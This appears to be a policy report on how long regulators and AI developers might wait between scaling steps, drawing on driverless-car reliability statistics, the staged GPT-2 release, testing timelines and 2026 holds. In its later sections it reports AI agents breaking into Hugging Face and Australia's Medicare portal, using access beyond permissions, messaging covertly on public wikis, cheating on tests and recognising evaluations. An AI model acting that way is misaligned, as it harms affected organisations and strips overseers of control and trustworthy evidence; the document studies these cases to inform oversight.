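In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a developer would need to drive them 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to Strigini (2021). At the time, the largest test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. *Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving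 alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

Driverless fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it would have passed 275 million in the second week of July.

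But this did not complete the test, because the calculation requires zero deaths over the whole distance. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. If one death counts, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach around April 2027. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to give separate statistics for fatal crashes.

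More frequent harms are much easier to measure. Waymo reports that its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. A developer could show that its cars have injury crashes no more often than human drivers do by driving about 800,000 miles without one. Waymo's fleet drives that far in a day and a half. With about 180 injury crashes on record, researchers can now estimate Waymo's rate directly instead of using the rule of three.

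Even a well-measured average can hide local differences. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, independently studied 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. But Clubic notes that in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people did. Miles are also evidence about a harm only if that harm could have happened during them. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so those miles can't show how often passengers are injured.

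### Cruise and the problem of unusual crashes

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded much earlier in the growth of driverless fleets. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. City officials had asked for smaller steps. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

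On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, 75 days after the vote, the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. It said the cars were unsafe and accused the company of not initially disclosing the dragging.

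Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without drivers. Even at a rate of one such crash per 10 million miles, they had roughly a 60% chance of driving that far without one, so Cruise's earlier record was almost no evidence about this fault.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) explains why faults like this matter even though each is rare. Suppose a car handles 50 kinds of unusual situation badly, and each comes up once in 100 million miles, so that together they cause trouble once every two million miles. A test of 10 million miles would probably reveal about five of them, and if the developer fixed all five, the car would still have 90% of its original failure rate.

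In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed minimum mileages between its permit stages. A developer of ordinary cars would have to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it could test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before it could apply to offer the cars to the public. For heavy trucks, each minimum would be 500,000 miles.

By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only cars with at least about 16 times the injury crash rate of human drivers. A car with five times the human rate would still have a 39% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The minimum would expose common problems, such as cars that stop in traffic for no reason, but it could not show that a car was safe. A fleet of Waymo's size could drive 50,000 miles in just over two hours, so the mileage minimum would slow a large company only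 if the rule also required a minimum time.

### Conversations, agent hours and the whole world

Many AI harms could occur in any conversation, so a popular model is soon used enough to measure how often they happen. If a billion people each have one conversation a week, a week without a reported case of a particular harm limits its rate to three per billion conversations, assuming every case is noticed and reported. If people report only one case in 100, a week without reports limits the rate only to three per 10 million.

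A catastrophe that affects the whole world differs from a car accident because there is only one world to observe. If such catastrophes happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of going t years without one is e^(−λt). This chance is 5% when λ ≈ 3/t, so after six months without a catastrophe, the rate could still be six a year.

| Harm counted | Exposure in six months | Highest rate not ruled out if nothing happens |
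|---|---|---|
| Harm in a conversation, with a billion conversations a week | 26 billion conversations | One in 8.7 billion |
| Break-in by an AI agent, with 10,000 agents running constantly | 44 million agent hours | One in 15 million hours |
| Death in a driverless car crash, at Waymo's present mileage | 100 million miles | Nearly three times the human rate |
| Worldwide catastrophe | Half a year | Six a year |

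A regulator relying on waiting alone would need 25 years without a worldwide catastrophe to show that the risk of one was below 1% a month, the limit that Lifland and colleagues used as an example. Showing that the risk was below 1% a year would take 300 years.

A large number of users does not necessarily solve this problem. If a single conversation could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a weapon, billions of conversations without a catastrophe are good evidence that this rarely happens. But if the catastrophe requires an ability that no model yet has, or thousands of copies acting together, most of those conversations did not test whether it could happen.

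The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If a model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do when that opportunity arrives. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when assessors drop this assumption and reason cautiously. Their confidence in the software grows more slowly as failure-free tests accumulate, reaches a maximum, and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run without failures can be a sign that the tests are too similar to reveal the fault.

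A dwell time can therefore provide good evidence about harms that occur across many separate uses and that somebody notices, such as private data leaking into answers or agents exceeding their permissions. It provides almost no direct evidence about a harm that could happen only once or that takes longer than the dwell time to develop. For those, the regulator would have to count smaller failures that might lead to the larger harm. Koopman and Wagner recommend investigating near misses in cars because they are usually much more common than crashes, and aviation regulators similarly counted shutdowns of a single engine. An AI regulator would also need a reason to think that a catastrophe would begin with the kind of failure it was counting.

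### Using what people knew before the trials

The rule of three leaves out what people knew before the trials began. Developers of a driverless car have also run simulations and checked the simple backup systems that stop the car when its main software makes a mistake. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge in its prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then update those probabilities as evidence arrives. But hardly anyone can honestly put a probability on every possible rate, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

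Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed, the assessor states only a target rate, ε, and how confident they are that the car meets it. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. For a test without failures, this prior places a car that meets the target exactly at ε. It places all the doubt just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out, because a car there is too dangerous but has the best chance of a clean record. Each clean mile then slightly raises the odds that the car is safe, and the number of miles needed is

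n = ln(odds wanted / odds before the test) / (p − ε).

Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% sure that a car is as safe as a human driver, which means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who was 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver starts at odds of 9 to 1. Those odds have to rise by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor began with 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

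Developers have a strong reason to exaggerate their initial confidence, because a higher starting figure shortens the test. A car's backup systems are simple enough for outsiders to check, which could justify a fairly high figure. An AI model has no simple part that guarantees good behaviour, so a regulator would have much less reason to accept a figure of 90%.

Doubt about the initial claim can also matter more than the claim itself. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a 90% chance that its risk per mission is one in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The average risk is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% chance of the higher risk. A thousand missions without an accident would nearly rule out the higher risk, because a system that dangerous would almost certainly have failed, and the average would fall to about one in seven million. If the higher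 risk were one in 100,000 instead, the same missions would hardly change its probability. The early part of a dwell time is therefore best at revealing systems that are much worse than their developers believed.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this reasoning into a schedule for expansion. They don't try to prove that a vehicle will be safe for its whole life. They calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap in that next stretch exceeds an agreed limit. The procedure has five steps:

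1. The assessors state how confident they are that the vehicle has no dangerous faults, or that its failure rate is too low to matter over the distances in question.
2. The authority sets the chance of no mishap that it requires for the next stretch, such as 90%.
3. A small fleet operates for a total of T vehicle-months without a mishap.
4. The fleet may then operate for a further k × T vehicle-months, where k depends on the figures from the first two steps.
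5. If there is still no mishap, the assessors add the new operation to T and repeat the calculation.

In their example, the assessors are 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and the authority wants a 90% chance of no accident. These figures give k = 3. One test car drives 10,000 kilometres without an accident in the first month, so three cars can run in the second. After four accident-free vehicle-months, the formula would allow 12 cars in the third month, but the example uses nine. That brings the accident-free record to 13 vehicle-months, which supports 39 more, so the nine cars could continue for another 4.3 months before anyone had to review the calculation.

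The value of k comes from the worst-case fault rate. A fault that caused frequent mishaps would already have caused one, and an extremely rare fault would probably not cause any during the next stretch. After 13 vehicle-months without a mishap, the worst rate is between these extremes, at about one mishap every 26 vehicle-months. The clean record would have reduced the chance that such a fault exists from 20% to about 13%. If it did exist, it would have a 78% chance of causing a mishap in the next 39 vehicle-months. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the 10% risk that the authority agreed to accept.

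Expansion must be slower when initial confidence is lower. For the same 90% requirement, initial confidence of 67% gives k = 1, so the next stretch of driving can be only as long as the record so far. At 26%, it can be only a fifth as long. A growing fleet also reaches its limit sooner. If new cars enter service at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so k = 3 after one clean year covers only one more year.

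With k = 3, an AI model's total use could quadruple at each stage, going from a million agent hours to about a billion in five stages. If each stage lasted a month, the minimum dwell time would be five months, compared with about ten for k = 1. The 10% risks would not simply add up over the five stages, because the 80% chance that the model has no relevant fault keeps the total risk below 20%. However, the assessors would need 80% confidence that the failure rate was low enough to make a mishap very unlikely over a billion hours, which is a very strong claim about a new model.

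The method is also unsuitable for risks where the authority could not accept a chance of mishap close to 10%. If the authority wants a 99% chance of no mishap, the assessors need initial confidence of 96% to justify even a further period as long as the record so far. Almost all the assurance then comes from what they believed before the model went into use.

A single mishap removes all the confidence that the method provides. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable for the early operation of a car that should have fewer than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres. For AI agents, no company could use the method for break-ins in general, since those had already happened by July 2026. A company could still use the method for a worse event that had not occurred, provided that everyone agreed on the definition beforehand.

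### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same, but developers keep updating the software in driverless cars. Koopman and Wagner point out that repeating a full road test before every update would be impractical. This leaves open how much of the driving record from earlier versions can count as evidence that the updated one is safe.

Many updates are repairs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the old record, count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start the test again. Suppose an assessor considers every failure rate equally likely before the test and wants to be 95% sure that the next 1,000 uses will all succeed.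 That takes about 19,000 successes if the record contains no failures and about 38,500 if it contains one. An AI developer that patches a model after an incident might therefore need twice the exposure, unless it can show that the patch works.

Larger changes are harder to account for. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to arguing that such systems are safe, advises that data from earlier versions is probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain how the new version differs from the old. Bishop and colleagues are less strict, and would count the old record in full toward the new version if the developer can show convincingly that the change has not made the vehicle less safe.

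How much the old evidence helps depends on how convincing the argument is that the vehicle will do no worse in the new conditions. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves to roads with fewer dangerous situations, and the assessors are 90% confident that it will do no worse there. With 200 clean test scenarios on the new roads and none from the old ones, they can be 84.4% confident in its safety. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old roads raises this to only 89.9%. Further old evidence adds almost nothing, because it does not reduce the doubt about whether the new roads are easier. Clean scenarios on the new roads raise confidence much more.

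A step up in training compute changes far more than moving a self-driving car to easier roads does. To treat a model's record at one compute level as evidence about the next, a regulator would have to assume that the larger model is no more likely to cause harm in a given task, that people will give it similar tasks, and that they will notice its failures just as often. Each assumption is doubtful. People give more capable models longer tasks with less supervision, and a more capable model may be better at hiding what it has done.

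The assumption about harm in a given task is probably the weakest. A model that has never broken into a bank may have been unwilling or may have lacked the skill, and its clean record would be the same either way. If it lacked the skill, the record is no evidence of how a successor with that skill would behave. If a regulator is only 70% confident that the next model is no more dangerous than the current one, even a perfect record at the current level cannot by itself justify more than 70% confidence in the next model's safety.

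A regulator could gather better evidence by comparing the old and new models directly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, discuss running machine-learning parts in shadow mode, where they process real data but their decisions have no effect. They also recommend keeping separate records for different conditions, since a vision system that does well on average may still fail in heavy rain. A developer could give the new model copies of tasks that the old one had handled and count how often each tried to exceed its permissions, with separate counts for coding, security work and long unsupervised tasks. That would test whether the new model was worse on the kinds of work people already gave the old one. It would not cover work that only the new model could do, so the regulator would have to build that part of the record from the beginning.

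## How long AI developers have waited between steps

AI developers have some experience withholding a larger model while people use a smaller one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that wrote unusually coherent text. The company had already trained four sizes of the model but released them over nine months because it feared people would use the largest for fake news, spam and online abuse.

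### GPT-2 in four sizes

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Increase | Work before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | – | Watching forums for misuse; first tests of detectors for machine-written text |
| May | 355 million | 2.9x | Research with outside partners on how convincing the text was, its biases and its use by extremists |
| August | 774 million | 2.2x | A second survey of readers; a stronger detector |
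| November | 1.5 billion | 2x | – |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI intended to use what it learned from releasing each size of GPT-2 to decide about releasing the next. OpenAI did not set a minimum wait or a threshold for moving to the next size. In August 2019 it planned to release the full model in a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change that plan.

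OpenAI looked for signs of misuse on public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but few seemed to have the skill to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues found no working code for misuse, though they accepted that states and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

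Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small rise between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write consistent propaganda for four ideologies, and a simple detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model's text to 74% on the largest's.

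By November OpenAI had a better detector, with about 95% accuracy on text from the largest model. In August it had written that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. If one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 written by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that 95% was too low for a detector working alone, and released the model anyway. It had set no threshold for release beforehand, so it was free to decide which results mattered most.

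### What the nine months taught

Many researchers thought OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 had been unhelpful. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported Cohen's comments and those of Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, who called the staged release a useful experiment. EFF, a US digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks and that independent researchers could not study those risks without the model.

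These critics had identified a real weakness. The public could use only the sizes that OpenAI feared least, so OpenAI learned about the largest model mostly from its own tests and from partners with private access. A limit on training would remove even these sources, because the larger model would not yet exist.

Private access also took a lot of negotiation, since OpenAI agreed terms with each partner separately. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access to the next model over an unflattering report.

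The release was more successful at delaying others. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based partly on interviews with the researchers involved, calls it a partial success and estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. An academic quoted in the press had expected that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the model in a month or two. The computing would have cost about $25,000 to $50,000. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, some of which chose not to publish. The team behind Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, also held back its largest version, although its lead author disagreed with OpenAI and gave the model to researchers who emailed him.

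By November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, so the last few weeks of waiting probably protected nobody. OpenAI kept to its plan mainly to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. Other staged releases have ended much sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the model itself later, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days.

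### Learning from frequent releases

OpenAI later adopted an approach it calls iterative deployment, releasing successive models often so that society can learn from each one. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI and make rules for it. It also argued that the best way to handle the problems of deployment was a tight cycle of rapid learning and careful changes.

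This doctrine, like a minimum dwell time, relies on learning from use. But a company that wants to learn from each release has a reason to bring out the next one soon. A minimum dwell time makes sense only if some lessons take longer to learn than the company would choose to wait.

The main objection to iterative deployment is that releases also speed up rivals. Several groups built their own versions of GPT-2 using only the paper and the smallest model. Competitors can now learn more from a release by distilling the model. A release can also push a competitor to release its own model sooner. If that happens often, the industry may reach the next level before anyone has learned much from the current one. The objection is weaker when rivals already know the methods. Several groups were working on models like GPT-2 in early 2019 and might have published them within months anyway.

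### From months of testing to days

As releases became more frequent, testers had less time before each one. GPT-4 had six months of safety testing before its launch in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of o3, a model trained to reason at length, had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week and that one told the Financial Times the approach was reckless.

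Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a source who said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If testing had lasted three weeks, the model might have been released before they were found. However, testers can work faster once they know what to look for, and OpenAI cited a similar improvement, saying that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models. The company replied that these were nearly identical to the final ones.

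*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and outside testers have published. These include the periods for tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
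| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Each of these figures covers one organisation's share of the programme, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's six months, which covered the whole programme. The figures do not decline steadily after 2024. METR had much longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview, and GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose tester had the 20 business days of access that the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations.

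The short periods limited what testers could conclude. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. AISI could not check whether the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

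More time before release would not have solved every problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, cheated on tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks over 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR also worried that future models might seem better behaved only because training had taught them to avoid detection. It concluded that ordinary pre-release testing could not settle this question, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A longer hold would help settle it only if evaluators also got that access.

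### Anthropic's intervals between tests

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied the company's safeguards to what its models could do. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute rose fourfold, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

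The October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but let six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements accumulate before a new full assessment. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, centers on a published roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months. The company had earlier pledged to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, but under version 3.0 it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

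All these intervals are limits on how long Anthropic may go without testing or reporting, not minimum waits before the next step. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could pass its tests on Monday and start a run four times larger on Tuesday. It could take three such steps in three months if it tested after each one and had the required safeguards.

The two kinds of rule would work well together. At the present pace, effective compute rises fourfold in roughly six months. Better algorithms would keep raising it during a hold on raw compute. Tests every three months would show how much more capable the models had become and help the regulator decide whether to extend the hold.

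### The holds of 2026

In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job. Some jobs could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

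OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to secure and attack its research systems and to extend its monitoring. It disclosed the pause on 18 August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

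The large run resembled a compute step on a smaller scale, because OpenAI waited for evidence from smaller runs before starting it. The smaller runs were meant to show how the models behaved, test the safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold four days later.

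OpenAI delayed Astra, its next flagship model, for a different reason. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first statement.

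That time produced test results but no experience of public use. OpenAI built a test with tempting targets, based on the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can recognise tests. The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

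Later in September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found.

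Reports differ on when this incident happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, which would mean it began on 20 September. The later date fits other press reports and is probably right.

| What OpenAI held back | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
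|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models using code or internet tools in research | Hugging Face break-in | Varied by job | Each job met the new security controls |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
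| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | 27 days from the warning | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| Training of its most capable models | Research model reached the internet | About 11 days | Flaws fixed and internet access blocked |

OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned public release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. OpenAI made the decision at a gate and set no date for trying again.

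Anthropic's pause was similar to OpenAI's but smaller. In mid-August the company said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations. These environments are simulated tasks that a model practises on, so Anthropic could remove the riskier ones and continue the rest of its training.

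### Whether any hold was scheduled

Each of these holds began after an incident or a worrying test result, and most lasted until the company thought it had fixed the problem. None appears to have been a minimum period set in advance. Astra's delay came closest to following an existing rule, but that rule required safeguards, not a minimum wait, so OpenAI could have released the model as soon as the safeguards were finished.

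Anthropic's 14-day wait, adopted later in the year, is an exception because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. OpenAI now restricts internal use of Astra models for an initial period before its staff can use them more widely as coding agents. It moved faster with the public release of GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model to a limited set of organisations first and planned to extend it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, which left little time to learn from the first group.

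The holds were also short relative to the growth of training compute, which currently increases by only about 6% in two weeks and 13% in 27 days. They gave engineers time to repair known weaknesses but little time to find others. OpenAI spent its summer pause strengthening its research systems, but a model still got access to the internet in September.

Cost gives companies a reason to keep holds short. OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused great expense and delays in its research, and estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

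The companies decided when to stop and resume. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay voluntarily. The US government had more influence over GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of trusted partners, with general release to follow within weeks. OpenAI has made stopping partly automatic. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company still decides when to resume. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

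## How late evidence arrived in the 2026 agent incidents and a laboratory trial

In 2026, AI developers paused mostly because something had gone wrong, but several of that year's incidents stayed unknown outside the companies for months. A regulator deciding whether to allow the next step in training compute would face the same delay, because it could use only the evidence it had received by then. The 2026 incidents provide some of the first measurements of this delay for AI agents, which are models that act on their own by running code or using websites.

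### From event to publication

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | Probably 25 May 2026 | – | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
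| Google breach | May | – | – | About 19 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agents posted messages on public wikis | 11 May to 2 July | Some weeks before publication | – | 4 September | 116 days |
| OpenAI model used an exposed access key | 15 May | 25 May | – | 16 September | 124 days |
| OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
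| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it first | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | 10 days to OpenAI's statement, 46 to the full reports |
| OpenAI model inserted stray instructions into its own summaries | 18 July | 9 August | – | 16 September | 60 days |

Dashes mark dates that are unclear or cases with no obvious outside victim. The Medicare dates are in Australian time. OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach. Reports that give 84 days count from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date on which the government was told.

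The Medicare case has the fullest record, because a minister released almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct who knew what. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese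 reveals* (2026) reported it on the morning of 24 September.

Of the 97 days, 54 passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, another 29 before it told the agency, and 14 more before the public knew. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. But the portal stayed online with the same weakness for 88 days, and someone malicious could have found it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

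The break-in at Hugging Face came to light much faster because the company was monitoring its systems. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the activity, and that they connected it with Hugging Face the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), they made the connection when they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and learned that it had already done so.

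On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal system, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the same system failed in early July, the managers who led the response did not know how far this activity had gone. They cleaned up the system and let the evaluations resume, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI understood the problem 69 days after the first note.

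OpenAI (2026) described only the attack on Hugging Face in its first statement, on 21 July. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that models in other evaluations had got into a few more. Its full technical report followed on 26 August. Anyone deciding on the next compute step in the last week of July would have known that a serious incident had occurred, but very little about its cause or extent.

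Outside researchers revealed the wiki incident on 4 September, after the Hugging Face attack had prompted them to look for stray agents (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). OpenAI's agents had spent weeks leaving each other messages on websites that anyone can edit, mainly a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A moderator had removed some of the posts as spam on 2 June. Willison quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed insiders, that OpenAI had known for weeks. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

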